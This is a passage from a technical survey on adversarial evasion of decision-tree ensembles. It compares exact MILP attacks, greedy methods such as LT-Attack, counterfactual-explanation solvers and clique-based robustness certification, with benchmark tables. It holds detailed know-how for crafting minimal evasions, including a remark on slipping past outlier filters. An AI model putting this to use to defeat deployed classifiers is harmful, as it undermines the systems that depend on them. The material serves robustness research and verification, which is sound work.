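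The relaxed minimum is a lower bound on r*, so a defender could accept it as a guarantee without computing r* exactly. Chen and colleagues tested this on boosted trees under L∞, with features scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows averages for ordinary models and models trained to resist attacks.

| Dataset | Ordinary: exact r* | Ordinary: relaxed bound | Robustly trained: exact r* | Robustly trained: relaxed bound |
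|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.064 | 0.400 | 0.078 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.264 | 0.019 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.0028 | 0.00035 | 0.0084 | 0.00031 |

The relaxed bound is at best about a third of the true value here. On HIGGS, robust training tripled r*, but the relaxed bound fell slightly. Solving the relaxation also saved little time, taking 50 minutes per example on the ordinary HIGGS model, compared with 68 for the exact solution.

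The bound is weak because the relaxed program allows weighted averages of inputs. The victim satisfies every constraint except the one requiring a change of class, and a real evasion satisfies them all. Because the constraints are linear, a weighted average of the two also satisfies them as long as its score reaches zero. Suppose the victim has a score of −1 and a distant input has a score of +9. An average of nine parts victim and one part distant input has a score of zero in the relaxed program, at a tenth of the distance. The relaxed L∞ bound is therefore at most a tenth of the distance to that input, even if every input in between is safe.

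### Where exact solving stops

The number of variables and constraints grows linearly with the size of the ensemble, but the search time can grow exponentially. Zhang and colleagues measured the average solving time per example for boosted trees under the L∞ norm, using the Gurobi solver with 20 threads.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Robustly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.013 s | 0.010 s |
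| Diabetes | 0.084 s | 0.039 s |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 28.7 s | 177 s |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 375 s | 20 min |
| Forest cover type | 10 min | 14 min |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 15 min | 74 min |
| HIGGS | 52 min | 73 min |

At 52 minutes each, 500 test examples would take about 18 days. Solving time also depends on the distance measure. The ordinary MNIST model took 32.5 seconds under L2 instead of 375 under L∞, and the Fashion-MNIST model took 49 seconds instead of 15 minutes. This is probably because L∞ counts only the largest change, so many candidate solutions tie and the solver can discard fewer of them.

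Robust training made the larger models slower to solve, and the solver did not finish solving one model hardened by Kantchelian and colleagues. It found exact solutions for all four distances on their ordinary boosted model, which had 1,000 trees of depth 4. The hardened model had 1,000 trees of depth 6 and was trained with evasions added to the data at every round. After a day on a six-core machine, the solver was still creating new copies of the problem. The team instead started it from an evasion found by a fast heuristic and settled for the best one it had found after an hour.

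If the search stops before finishing, the best evasion found so far gives an upper bound on r*, and the smallest relaxed minimum among the remaining copies gives a lower bound. For the hardened model, Kantchelian and colleagues reported only the upper bound, so its true r* may be smaller than they reported.

### Asking about one radius

A defender who only needs to know whether a model is safe within a fixed radius ε can drop the objective and check whether the constraints have any solution. Under L∞, fixing the radius also determines the values of many variables. A predicate is 1 if its threshold lies above x + ε, because every allowed input passes the test, and 0 if its threshold is at or below x − ε, because every allowed input fails. The solver only has to decide the remaining predicates. In the one-tree example with ε = 0.5, all three predicates are fixed and every allowed input lands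 in leaf 1, which proves robustness without any search.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, used this version with the open-source solver SCIP. They varied the depth of random forests from 3 to 9 and the number of trees from 5 to 125. Verification time grew exponentially with both, or at least as a high power of them. In a separate comparison of eight training methods on six datasets, verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds on a single core. The fastest methods for training robust forests produced models that took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. This slows down tuning for robustness, since each candidate setting has to be verified as well as trained.

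Neither forests nor boosted trees are reliably easier for a MILP solver to verify. Gerlach and colleagues found boosted trees about ten times faster to verify than most forests, but under L2, Zhang and colleagues' MNIST forest took 4.6 seconds per example, compared with 32.5 for their boosted model. The two teams used different solvers, and one tested a fixed radius while the other looked for the smallest change. Gerlach and colleagues also tuned the size of each model separately, and they could not tell how much of the difference came from size.

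### Tighter and smaller programs

Later formulations are designed to give the solver better relaxed bounds or fewer binary variables. Much of this work comes from operations research, where the usual goal is to find the input with the highest predicted score, such as the price with the highest predicted profit. Mišić's *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017) uses essentially the same predicates and leaf constraints as Kantchelian and colleagues, but maximises the score instead of minimising a distance. For large ensembles, the solver starts without some of the constraints, checks its current solution against each tree, and adds any constraints that the solution violates.

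Biggs and Perakis show that the relaxed version of Mišić's program can have fractional solutions even for a single tree with two splits on one feature. One of their remedies, which they name the "elbow" constraint, applies when one split on a feature lies below another on the same feature. In the one-tree example, leaf 2 holds the inputs with x0 between 1 and 2. These pass the test x0 < 2 and fail x0 < 1, so one can add

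l2 ≤ p0 − p1

The fractional solution above has l2 = 2/7 and p0 − p1 = 0, so this constraint excludes it. Adding the constraint raises the relaxed L1 minimum from 4/7 to 2/3, but not to 1, because the program can still average the victim with an input in leaf 2.

Their other main proposal replaces the predicates with the feature values themselves. If leaf l has the interval from bl to ul on feature w, and zl is its leaf variable, each tree needs only two constraints per feature:

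Σ bl·zl ≤ w ≤ Σ ul·zl

For a single tree with no further constraints, every corner point of the relaxed program is a whole-number solution, so a linear program suffices. This is not guaranteed for ensembles, or for a single tree with an added constraint such as a required score. Including w in the program makes it easy to state relations between features, such as minimum ≤ mean.

Biggs and Perakis compared how quickly the programs could maximise the score of random forests, with a limit of 30 minutes. The forests had up to 32 trees, with about 2,900 leaves per tree and one to five features. With 16 trees, the version with feature values took 103 seconds on average. Mišić's version averaged at least 1,111 seconds, since 42% of its runs hit the limit. With 32 trees, 32% of runs didn't finish for the version with feature values, compared with 76% for Mišić's. But on real data about concrete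 and wine, Mišić's version was sometimes faster when there were more features. A better relaxed bound also doesn't guarantee a faster search, as another of their programs had much tighter bounds but ran significantly slower, perhaps because each of its constraints involves more variables. Attack problems often have dozens or hundreds of features, so the gains on small problems may not apply to them.

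Parmentier and Vidal's program, OCEAN, instead reduces the number of binary variables by using one for each level of each tree. This variable determines whether the input goes left or right at that level, so a full tree of depth 8 needs only 8 of them, although it has 255 tests. Continuous variables represent the input's path as a flow that starts at 1 at the root and divides between the children of each node. Once the binary variables are fixed, all the flow at each level must go the same way, so it follows a single path. Other continuous variables ensure that some set of feature values is consistent with the paths through all the trees.

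Integer programs can also be made faster for special kinds of ensemble. Zhang and colleagues cite one for trees whose inputs and outputs are all binary, which runs about four times faster than the general program.

### The same program as an explanation

OCEAN computes counterfactual explanations, which the person receiving them has to be able to act on, so the program can hold a feature such as place of birth fixed or allow age only to increase. With more than two classes, it requires the desired class to have a higher score than each of the others.

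Exact solutions matter here because someone who follows a heuristic's result may make a much larger change than necessary. Khouna and colleagues report that heuristics have overshot the smallest change by factors of more than ten. They compared OCEAN with their own program, CPCF, which uses constraint programming. CPCF represents each numerical feature as a single integer variable, the index of the interval that contains the feature's value, and its solver repeatedly eliminates values that the constraints make impossible.

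On random forests that average the probabilities of 100 trees of depth 5, CPCF's median times ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, and OCEAN's from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. These times include building the program. Without that step, the two were about equally fast. CPCF's advantage was especially large under L2 on datasets with many numerical features, because OCEAN has to square continuous feature values, which makes its linear program quadratic, while CPCF looks up a precomputed distance for each interval.

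A different method, maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), was fastest when each tree cast a single vote. It searches for an assignment of true-or-false variables that gives the lowest total penalty for broken conditions. Vote counts are easy to encode this way, but numerical leaf values require much larger encodings, and MaxSAT was not competitive on ensembles that use them.

The smallest change can also produce an input unlike any real one. Parmentier and Vidal guard against this with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that separate unusual inputs from the rest after only a few splits. They encode these trees with leaf constraints like those for the classifier and add a constraint that the input's average path must be long enough. In the tests by Khouna and colleagues, all of OCEAN's solutions were plausible by this standard with the constraint, compared with 18% to 96% without it, depending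 on the dataset. Parmentier and Vidal had found little effect on running time, but in the newer tests the constraint made OCEAN 1.7 to 5.3 times slower. An attacker could add the same constraint to get past a filter that rejects unusual inputs.

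## Greedy attacks that use the structure of the trees

An exact solver can need more than an hour for one input. This is too slow for testing a large model on thousands of examples, or for training a model on new evasions in every round. Greedy attacks are much faster but do not guarantee the smallest change. They improve an input in steps, taking the best one available each time, and stop when they reach a goal or no step helps. Most of the attacks in this section are white-box, so the attacker knows exactly how far each step has to go.

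### Changing one feature at a time

Kantchelian and colleagues give a fast attack for the L0 distance, based on coordinate descent, alongside their exact program. For an input classified as negative, the attack repeatedly changes the single feature whose change raises the score the most, until the class flips.

Most of the computation goes into finding the best feature to change. A brute-force search tries one value from every interval of every feature and runs the whole ensemble on each. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid this with symbolic prediction, which goes through each tree once and finds the leaves the input could reach if exactly one feature changed.

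The traversal starts at the root and considers both branches of every test. It carries a "symbolic input", which is a record of the limits that the tests so far have placed on each feature. The record also shows which feature, if any, must differ from the victim's value. At each branch, one of three things happens:

- If the victim's value meets the branch's condition, the traversal notes the limit and continues.
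- If the victim's value does not meet it and no other feature has had to change, the traversal marks this feature as the changed one and narrows its allowed interval.
- If a second feature would have to change, or no value meets all the limits, the traversal abandons the branch and everything below it.

The traversal returns the changed feature, its allowed interval and the resulting change in score for each leaf it reaches, except the victim's own.

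For example, the single tree from the section on hardness tests x1 ≤ 5 first, then x2 ≤ 6 on the left or x2 ≤ 3 on the right. The victim is again (4, 2), which falls in the far-left leaf. Reaching the second leaf requires only raising x2 above 6. Reaching the third requires only raising x1 above 5, because the victim already meets x2 ≤ 3. The last leaf requires changing both features, to x1 > 5 and x2 > 3, so the traversal abandons it. In a deep tree, abandoning a branch near the root can rule out most of the leaves.

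The attack then combines the reports from all the trees. In the three-tree example from the first section, the victim (4, 2) has a score of −2.5, and each tree produces one report:

| Tree | Feature | Allowed interval | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | above 5 | +2 |
| 2 | x2 | above 3 | +2 |
| 3 | x1 | above 7 | +2.5 |

Adding up the reports for each feature and interval gives the total effect of each possible change on the score. Moving x1 to between 5 and 7 adds 2, moving it above 7 adds 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, and moving x2 above 3 adds 2. The attack therefore moves x1 above 7, which raises the score to +2 and flips the class in one step. This is the smallest possible change under L0. Under L∞ it is three times the minimum, because the attack ignores how far a feature moves.

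### How much symbolic prediction saves

Let |f| be the size of the model, which is proportional to its total number of tests, and let |T| be the number of trees. If the trees are balanced, brute force takes O(|f||T| log(|f|/|T|)) time per step, because it tries about |f| inputs and each passes through |T| trees of depth log(|f|/|T|). Symbolic prediction takes O(|f| log |f|) time, including the final sort.

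Symbolic prediction is faster than brute force by roughly a factor of the number of trees, reduced somewhat by the ratio of the logarithms. Kantchelian and colleagues call the improvement exponential, but both running times are polynomial. Their boosted model has 1,000 trees of depth 4, with up to 15 tests each, or up to 15,000 in all. Brute force would need about 15,000 × 1,000 × 4 = 60 million operations per step. Symbolic prediction needs about 15,000 × 14 = 210,000, nearly 300 times fewer, ignoring constant factors. This speed let them generate more than 11 million altered digits while training their hardened model.

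### When single features mislead

On stumps, where each feature contributes to the score separately, this attack always finds the smallest L0 change. It can miss the smallest change when trees combine features. Suppose a model has three yes-or-no features, and its score is −3 when all are off. The score rises by 1 if the first feature is on and by 4 if the second and third are both on. Only the first feature raises the score on its own, so the attack switches it on. It must then switch on the other two as well, making three changes when the second and third alone would have been enough.

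The published loop also stops only when the class changes. If several features have to change together and changing each one alone lowers the score, the attack can switch a feature on and off forever.

### Changing one leaf at a time

The leaf-tuple attack (LT-Attack) of Zhang and colleagues works in the opposite direction, starting from an input that already has the wrong class and moving it closer to the victim input. It also handles the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, for which the size of each change matters.

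1. Add random noise to the victim until the class flips, then use binary search along the line back to the victim to shorten the change.
2. List the valid leaf tuples that differ from the current one in exactly one tree.
3. Among those with the wrong class, choose the one whose cell is closest to the victim.
4. If it is closer than the current cell, move there and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

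A single leaf change can alter several features at once. In the single tree above, the second and third leaves are the positive ones. If the attack starts just above x2 = 6 with x1 = 4, its L∞ distance from the victim is 4. Lowering x2 alone returns the input to the victim's negative leaf, and raising x1 alone takes it to the other negative leaf. A search that changes one feature at a time therefore gets stuck there. LT-Attack can switch to the third leaf, raising x1 just past 5 and returning x2 to 2, which reduces the distance to 1. In a single tree, every other leaf is one leaf change away, so the attack always finds the smallest evasion.

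With more trees, the new leaf's box must overlap the cell formed by all the other trees' leaves. Suppose the attack starts from (8, 4) in the three-tree example, without the binary search. This point falls in the right leaf of all three trees, and the L∞ distance is 3. Switching Tree 3 to its left leaf gives the cell 5 < x1 ≤ 7, x2 > 3, which is still classified as positive and is at distance 1. The attack stops there, at the true minimum, because switching Tree 1 or Tree 2 makes the class negative and switching Tree 3 back increases the distance.

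### Why only some trees need checking

An ensemble with hundreds of trees has thousands of possible leaf changes, but most of them cannot bring the input closer to the victim. LT-Attack places the input at the point of its cell nearest to the victim. On every feature where this point still differs from the victim, it lies against an edge of the cell set by some tree's leaf box. Zhang and colleagues call such trees "bound trees".

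A closer cell must bring at least one feature closer to the victim's value, so it has to cross one of these edges, which requires changing the leaf of the tree that sets that edge. Every closer neighbour therefore differs from the current tuple in a bound tree, and the attack can ignore the other neighbours. At the starting cell in the example (x1 > 7, x2 > 3), Tree 3 sets the edge at 7 and Tree 2 sets the edge at 3. Tree 1's box begins at 5, away from the point, so changing its leaf cannot bring the cell closer yet.

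For each bound tree, the attack intersects the boxes of all the other trees. It then searches the bound tree, following only branches that overlap this intersection. Every leaf it reaches gives a valid tuple. The intersection is usually small and contains few of the tree's thresholds, so the attack reaches few leaves. On the HIGGS model, an average of 13.5 of the 300 trees were bound trees, and each step had only 24 neighbours to compare.

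Each comparison also takes little computation, because the attack can subtract the old leaf value from the score and add the new one instead of running the model again. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a whole step takes about as much work as one ordinary prediction.

### What the stopping point guarantees

When LT-Attack stops, every neighbour that differs by one leaf and is closer to the victim has the victim's class. Zhang and colleagues prove that combining the leaves of these neighbours cannot produce a closer evasion either.

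To see why, suppose that several leaf changes, each valid and closer on its own, together gave a closer evasion. If at least one of them does not move the score towards the victim's class, that change alone keeps the wrong class. If all of them do, the change that moves the score least moves it no further than all of them together. Since the input keeps its wrong class after all the changes, it would also keep it after that one. Either way, a closer one-leaf evasion would exist, and the attack would not have stopped.

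Any closer evasion that the attack misses must therefore require at least one leaf change that is invalid on its own or does not bring the input closer. This happens in the three-tree example. From (8, 2), the attack starts in the cell x1 > 7, x2 ≤ 3, at an L∞ distance of 3. The best evasion, near (5, 3), requires Tree 2 to switch to its right leaf and Tree 3 to its left. The attack stops immediately because switching Tree 3 first makes the class negative, while switching Tree 2 first keeps it positive but leaves the L∞ distance at 3 and raises the L1 distance from 3 to 4. Attacks that move along the class boundary also get stuck here, although searching over leaves avoids some of the other places where they get stuck.

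### Restarts, random nudges and shared thresholds

Zhang and colleagues run the attack from 20 random starting points and keep the best result. In the example, the attack reaches the minimum from (8, 4) but not from (8, 2), so trying several starting points makes success more likely. The running time grows in proportion to the number of starting points.

When the attack gets stuck, it tries up to 300 random nudges, in which each feature has a 0.1 probability of changing, and resumes the search if one gives a closer evasion. A nudge can change several features at once, so it can reach points that no sequence of improving one-leaf steps would reach.

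Ties are common under L1 and L∞, and the attack breaks them by choosing the neighbour with the smaller L2 distance.

Shared thresholds cause another difficulty. If two trees both test x1 ≤ 5 and the current input lies just above 5, neither tree can switch to its left leaf without the other, since x1 would have to be both above 5 and at most 5. Shared thresholds are common in image data, where pixels have only 256 possible values. LT-Attack therefore allows several trees to change in one step if they share the threshold that the input crosses.

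### How large the neighbourhood should be

Zhang and colleagues compared LT-Attack with two simpler searches. The first moves the input just outside its cell on one feature at a time. It is quick but misses leaves that can be reached only by changing several features. The second goes through every leaf of every tree and moves the input to the nearest point in that leaf's box, regardless of which leaves the input then reaches in the other trees. It covers more possibilities than LT-Attack but has to run the full model for each one.

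The table gives the average L2 distance and the time per example on ordinary boosted models. The first three searches ran without random nudges.

| Search | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | HIGGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.229 (0.07 s) | 0.181 (0.06 s) | 0.011 (0.02 s) |
| LT-Attack without nudges | 0.108 (0.11 s) | 0.096 (0.22 s) | 0.009 (0.03 s) |
| Every leaf, other trees free | 0.081 (2.37 s) | 0.080 (3.93 s) | 0.008 (3.17 s) |
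| LT-Attack with nudges | 0.072 (0.24 s) | 0.073 (0.40 s) | 0.008 (0.04 s) |
| Exact solver | 0.043 (32.5 s) | 0.049 (49.3 s) | 0.007 (13 min) |

On MNIST, the one-leaf neighbourhood cuts the distance by more than half compared with single features and takes little extra time. The larger neighbourhood reduces the distance further but takes about 23 times as long. On both image datasets, random nudges give a smaller distance than the larger neighbourhood in about a tenth of the time.

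### How close LT-Attack comes to the minimum

The full attack, with restarts and nudges, comes close to the exact minimum on most datasets. These are average L∞ distances for ordinary boosted models, with features scaled from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Exact r* | LT-Attack | Ratio | LT-Attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 1.06 | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 1.05 | 0.002 s |
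| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 1.49 | 0.222 s |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 0.014 | 0.029 | 2.07 | 0.237 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.028 | 2.15 | 0.370 s |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 1.25 | 0.051 s |
| Forest cover type | 0.028 | 0.032 | 1.14 | 0.038 s |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.036 s |

LT-Attack was about 1,600 times faster than the exact solver on MNIST and 87,000 times faster on HIGGS. In the same tests, attacks that use only the model's outputs were slower and less precise on both datasets. The best of them on MNIST, Cube, reached a perturbation of 0.056 in 4.42 seconds.

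The ratios are approximate. For the four slowest models, Zhang and colleagues averaged the exact results over 50 examples and LT-Attack's results over 500. The HIGGS distances have only one significant digit, so the true ratio for that dataset could be noticeably above or below 1.

On random forests, LT-Attack and the exact method ran on the same 100 examples, and LT-Attack's distances were close to the exact ones. Its average L2 distance matched the exact average, to the precision reported, on six of nine datasets and was at most 7% larger on the others. Under L∞, the largest gap was 17%.

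The image models are the hardest for the attack. They have 784 features and hundreds of trees, so the best evasion often combines many small changes that do not help individually. The ties under L∞ probably contribute too, because the MNIST ratio is lower under L2, at 1.67. The largest ratio in all the tests was 2.33, for a robustly trained MNIST model under L1.

On HIGGS, the leaf tuples of LT-Attack's starting points differed from the exact solution's in a median of 62 of the 300 trees. Without random nudges, the search got stuck at tuples that still differed in a median of 23 trees. By a rough estimate, reaching the minimum would have required changing up to eight leaves at once for half of the examples. Checking all combinations of eight leaves would be far too slow.

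This error can distort comparisons between models. Robust training raised the average L∞ distance on MNIST about tenfold as measured by LT-Attack, from 0.029 to 0.290, but the exact distance rose about nineteenfold, from 0.014 to 0.270. LT-Attack overestimated the distance by a larger factor on the ordinary model, which made the training look less effective than it was.

### Searching where there are training points

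Another way to limit the search is to consider only regions that contain training data. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) starts from an exact attack that finds the point nearest the input in every region of the other class and keeps the closest. This attack works on any classifier that divides the input space into convex regions with one class each, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, but a large forest has far too many regions to search them all.

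The approximate version, RBA-Appr, takes the training points nearest to the victim whose labels differ from the victim's predicted class. It finds the region containing each of these points and moves the victim to the nearest point in each region. The random forest experiments used 100 regions per victim.

Yang and colleagues argue that the result is always a valid evasion because each region contains a training point with a different label. This holds only if the model classifies those training points correctly. If it assigns one of them to the victim's class, it assigns the whole region to that class, and moving the victim there does not change the prediction. An attacker can avoid this by checking the model's prediction for each region.

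On random forests, RBA-Appr found smaller L∞ changes than a hard-label attack on five of nine datasets. It does worse on larger ensembles. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it came close to the minimum on the four-tree breast-cancer model (0.247 versus 0.222), but on MNIST its average distance was 0.983, about 70 times the minimum and close to the largest possible change to a pixel.

More trees cut the input space into smaller cells. To enter the cell around a training point, the victim example has to match that point closely on almost every feature the trees test. If the point is an image of a different digit, a few of its pixels may differ from the victim's by the full range from black to white. The nearest evasion usually lies in a cell with no training points, which RBA-Appr never searches. RBA-Appr also slows down as the training set grows. On HIGGS, which has 10.5 million training points,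 it took 55 seconds per example, while LT-Attack took 0.036 seconds.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, develop the same idea for explanations. Their method, LIRE, searches all "live" regions, those that contain at least one data point, and labels each with the forest's own prediction, so its results are always valid. There are never more live regions than data points, whereas the number of non-empty regions passed a million with only a handful of trees in their experiments. LIRE took less than a second on even their largest forests of ordinary trees. Staying near real data also makes the result more likely to resemble a real input.

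### Newer heuristics and their errors

Recent white-box heuristics have mostly come from research on explanations. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) compared two of them with the exact minimum on random forests with 100 trees of depth 5. One was LIRE, which they implemented themselves. The other was Feature Tweaking, a 2017 method that looks for a path to the desired class in one tree, changes the input to follow it, and checks whether the whole forest changes its prediction.

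| Dataset | LIRE: distance relative to minimum | Feature Tweaking: failed searches | Feature Tweaking: relative distance when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.3 | 93% | 1.6 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 1.1 | 41% | 1.0 |
| FICO (credit) | 1.3 | 63% | 1.0 |
| Diabetes | 2.4 | 79% | 3.2 |
| Seeds | 3.4 | 79% | 1.9 |

Feature Tweaking often fails because it considers one tree at a time, and changing one tree's vote rarely changes the forest's prediction. In the three-tree example, it would find the evasion above x1 = 7 because that path happens to produce the desired vote in both Tree 1 and Tree 3. It would miss the closer evasion near (5, 3), which needs changes suggested by two different trees. As the forests grew, Feature Tweaking failed more often and LIRE's results moved further from the minimum.

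Khouna and colleagues describe EECE, a 2025 method meant to correct this weakness. It uses the structure of the ensemble to choose which changes to try first, and live regions to make sure that it finds a valid result. Another approach replaces each sharp split with a smooth sigmoid so that gradient descent can be used. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that this approach was slow on large forests and often failed to find any change that flipped the prediction.

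*Counterfactual Maps* did not include LT-Attack in its comparison, although LT-Attack addresses the same mathematical problem. LT-Attack's results on random forests, within 17% of the minimum on average, suggest that it would do better than LIRE or Feature Tweaking. But those results come from different forests and datasets, so only a direct test could confirm this.

The comparison also includes a new exact method. It converts the forest into an equivalent set of labelled boxes and builds an index that can rule out whole groups of boxes at once. This preparation took between 0.2 seconds and about nine minutes, depending on the dataset. After that, finding the smallest change took 1 to 45 milliseconds on average. For forests small enough to convert, greedy search is little faster once the preparation is done. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially, and the conversion is still the main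 obstacle for larger models.

An attacker can also use an exact solver as a heuristic by stopping it early. Khouna and colleagues tracked the best solution that OCEAN and their constraint-programming method, CPCF, found over time on ensembles of 100 trees. CPCF found good solutions sooner, especially on random forests. Unlike a greedy attack, a stopped solver also gives a lower bound on r*.

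## Proving robustness by combining the boxes of leaves

To prove robustness, a defender has to rule out every valid leaf tuple of the other class within the attacker's reach. Exact MILP solving is often too slow for this, and the relaxed program gives weak bounds. For the L∞ distance, Chen and colleagues get much stronger bounds, usually in seconds, by working directly with the leaf boxes. As before, suppose the victim is negative.

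### Valid tuples as cliques

Under L∞, the inputs within ε of the victim form a box that runs from xj − ε to xj + ε on each feature. The method first discards every leaf whose box lies entirely outside this one. It then builds a graph with one vertex for each remaining leaf and links two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique (vertices that are all linked to one another) has at most one leaf from each tree, and a clique of K leaves has exactly one from each of the K trees.

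Every valid tuple within the radius is a clique of this kind, because its boxes share a point. The converse also holds, because boxes that overlap in pairs always have a point common to all of them. This needs a proof, since three circles, for example, can overlap in pairs without any point common to all three.

On any one feature, each box has an interval (lk, rk]. Let r be the smallest of the upper ends. No interval ends before r, and every interval starts before r because it overlaps the interval that ends at r. So r lies in all the intervals. Repeating this for each feature gives a point that lies in all the boxes. If we include the box around the victim among the boxes, this point is also within ε of the victim.

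The defender's question is now whether the leaf values of any K-clique add up to more than zero.

### How many cliques there can be

With at most n leaves per tree, there are at most n^K cliques, the same bound as for merging all the trees into one. A second bound comes from the geometry. The Kn leaf boxes have at most 2Kn ends on each feature, and these cut the feature into at most 2Kn + 1 intervals. With d features, this makes about (2Kn)^d cells. All inputs in a cell reach the same leaves, so there cannot be more valid tuples than cells. Chen and colleagues combine the two results and give the time for exact verification as

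min{ O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d) }

They derive the second term from the graph's boxicity, the smallest number of dimensions in which its vertices can be drawn as boxes that overlap exactly when the vertices are linked. The leaf graph has boxicity at most d because the leaf boxes already represent it in d dimensions. Chandran, Francis and Sivadasan, in *Geometric representation of graphs in low dimension using axis parallel boxes*, note that a graph with m vertices and boxicity d has only O((2m)^d) maximal cliques, which are cliques that no other vertex can join.

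For ten trees with 100 leaves each and two features, (2Kn)^d is 4 million, which a computer can handle easily, whereas n^K is 10^20. But the boosted model for the HIGGS physics data has 28 features and 300 trees of depth 8, with up to 256 leaves each, so the smaller of the two bounds is about 10^145.

An algorithm by Timothy Chan for the "weighted depth" problem halves the exponent d. *Tight Hardness Results for Maximum Weight Rectangles* (Backurs, Dikkala and Tzamos, 2016) discusses this problem, which is to find the point where the boxes that contain it have the largest total weight. If the boxes are leaves, trimmed to the part within the radius, and the weights are leaf values, the total weight at a point is the ensemble's score there. Chan's algorithm takes O(N^(d/2)) time for N boxes, so exact verification takes about (Kn)^(d/2) time.

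Backurs and colleagues also show that a substantially better exponent would lead to a breakthrough in finding the heaviest clique in a weighted graph. The same barrier applies to tree ensembles, because a tree with 2d splits can put any box in its own leaf, give that leaf the box's weight as its value, and give every other leaf zero. *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques* (2023) still gives d/2 as the best known exponent, which means about 10^68 steps for the HIGGS model.

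### Bounding the score in levels

A defender can prove robustness without listing the cliques by showing that an upper bound on the score within the radius is negative. The simplest upper bound is the sum of the highest reachable leaf value in each tree. This sum may be higher than any input's actual score, because it may combine leaves that no single input can reach.

Suppose the victim has x1 = 4 and the radius is 2, so x1 can be anything from 2 to 6. There are two trees:

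- Tree A gives −1 if x1 ≤ 5, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree B gives +0.5 if x1 ≤ 4.5, and −1.5 otherwise.

All four leaves are reachable. The best values are +1 and +0.5, so the separate bound is +1.5, which proves nothing. But the first value requires x1 > 5 and the second requires x1 ≤ 4.5. Merging the trees means listing only the pairs of leaves that overlap:

| Values of x1 | Tree A | Tree B | Sum |
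|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| above 4.5, up to 5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| above 5, up to 6 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The best score is now −0.5, so no input within the radius is positive and the victim is certifiably robust.

With hundreds of trees, merging all of them at once would take far too long. Chen and colleagues merge small groups instead:

1. Divide the trees into groups of T, where T is typically 2, 3 or 4.
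2. In each group, list every combination of leaves whose boxes overlap. Replace each combination with a single "pseudo-leaf" that has the shared box and the sum of the leaf values.
3. Add up the best value from each group. If the total is negative, the input is robust within the radius.
4. Otherwise, treat each group as one large tree and return to step 1.

An overlap of boxes is itself a box, so step 2 can use the same overlap test at every level. Within a group, the method adds one tree at a time and keeps only the combinations that overlap so far, which avoids trying all n^T combinations. Each round removes some impossible combinations and keeps all the possible ones, so the bound is valid after any round and further rounds never make it worse. Once only one group remains, the bound is the exact highest score.

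Adding a third tree can make a second round necessary. Let Tree C give +1 if x1 is above 4.5 and at most 5, and −0.2 otherwise. After the first round, Trees A and B together give at most −0.5 and Tree C gives at most +1, so the bound is +0.5. But Tree C gives +1 only where the other two add up to −2.5. Merging all three in a second round lowers the bound to −0.7, which certifies the victim.

Chen and colleagues also describe a tighter way to do step 3, which arranges the groups in a row and uses dynamic programming to find the path of leaves with the highest total in which each leaf overlaps the next. For Trees A and B alone, this gives the exact answer of −0.5 without merging. With Tree C added, the best path takes A's leaf above 5, B's leaf above 4.5 and C's leaf between 4.5 and 5, for a total of +0.5. The path bound fails here too, because the first and last leaves don't overlap even though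 neighbouring leaves do.

### From one radius to a lower bound on r*

The method turns these yes-or-no checks into a lower bound on r* by running a binary search over the radius. It tries a larger radius after each success and a smaller one after each failure, and after ten steps it returns the largest radius it certified. A larger radius can only add reachable leaves, so the bound on the score never falls as the radius grows.

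In the three-tree example from the first section, the victim (4, 2) can reach only one leaf in each tree at any radius below 1. The separate bound then equals the victim's score of −2.5, so no merging is necessary. At a radius just above 1, an evasion exists. Starting from the range 0 to 4, ten steps of the search would locate r* to within 0.004. In general, the search settles below r*, because a failure to prove robustness may only mean that the bound was too loose.

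With more than two classes, the method checks each possible target class separately. It takes the trees for the target class and the trees for the original class, and reverses the signs of the original class's leaf values, so a positive sum means the target class scores higher than the original. The result is the smallest certified radius over all the targets.

The argument works for any box, so the search region also does not have to be centred on the victim. Chen and colleagues let one pixel of a handwritten digit take any value while the others stay fixed, to find pixels that cannot change the prediction on their own. A defender can also let a whole set of features vary and check whether the remaining ones are enough to guarantee the prediction. Bassan and colleagues classify this check as coNP-complete for tree ensembles, even if every tree is small, so on large models a defender may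 again have to settle for a bound.

### How close the bounds come

Chen and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, using the simple sum in step 3. The table gives the average certified radius as a share of the average r*, with the time per example for merging and for the exact MILP solver. Merging times include all ten steps of the binary search.

| Dataset | Ordinary: share of r* | Ordinary: merging / exact | Robustly trained: share of r* | Robustly trained: merging / exact |
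|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 99% | 0.001 s / 0.012 s | 100% | 0.001 s / 0.009 s |
| Diabetes | 86% | 0.018 s / 0.061 s | 97% | 0.006 s / 0.034 s |
| ijcnn1 | 87% | 0.10 s / 4.6 s | 89% | 0.58 s / 2.5 s |
| Web spam | 66% | 0.40 s / 47 s | 73% | 0.35 s / 84 s |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 81% | 0.59 s / 23 s | 98% | 3.7 s / 92 s |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 100% | 5.1 s / 6 min | 96% | 12.6 s / 10 min |
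| Forest cover type | 79% | 3.4 s / 6 min | 70% | 4.8 s / 5 min |
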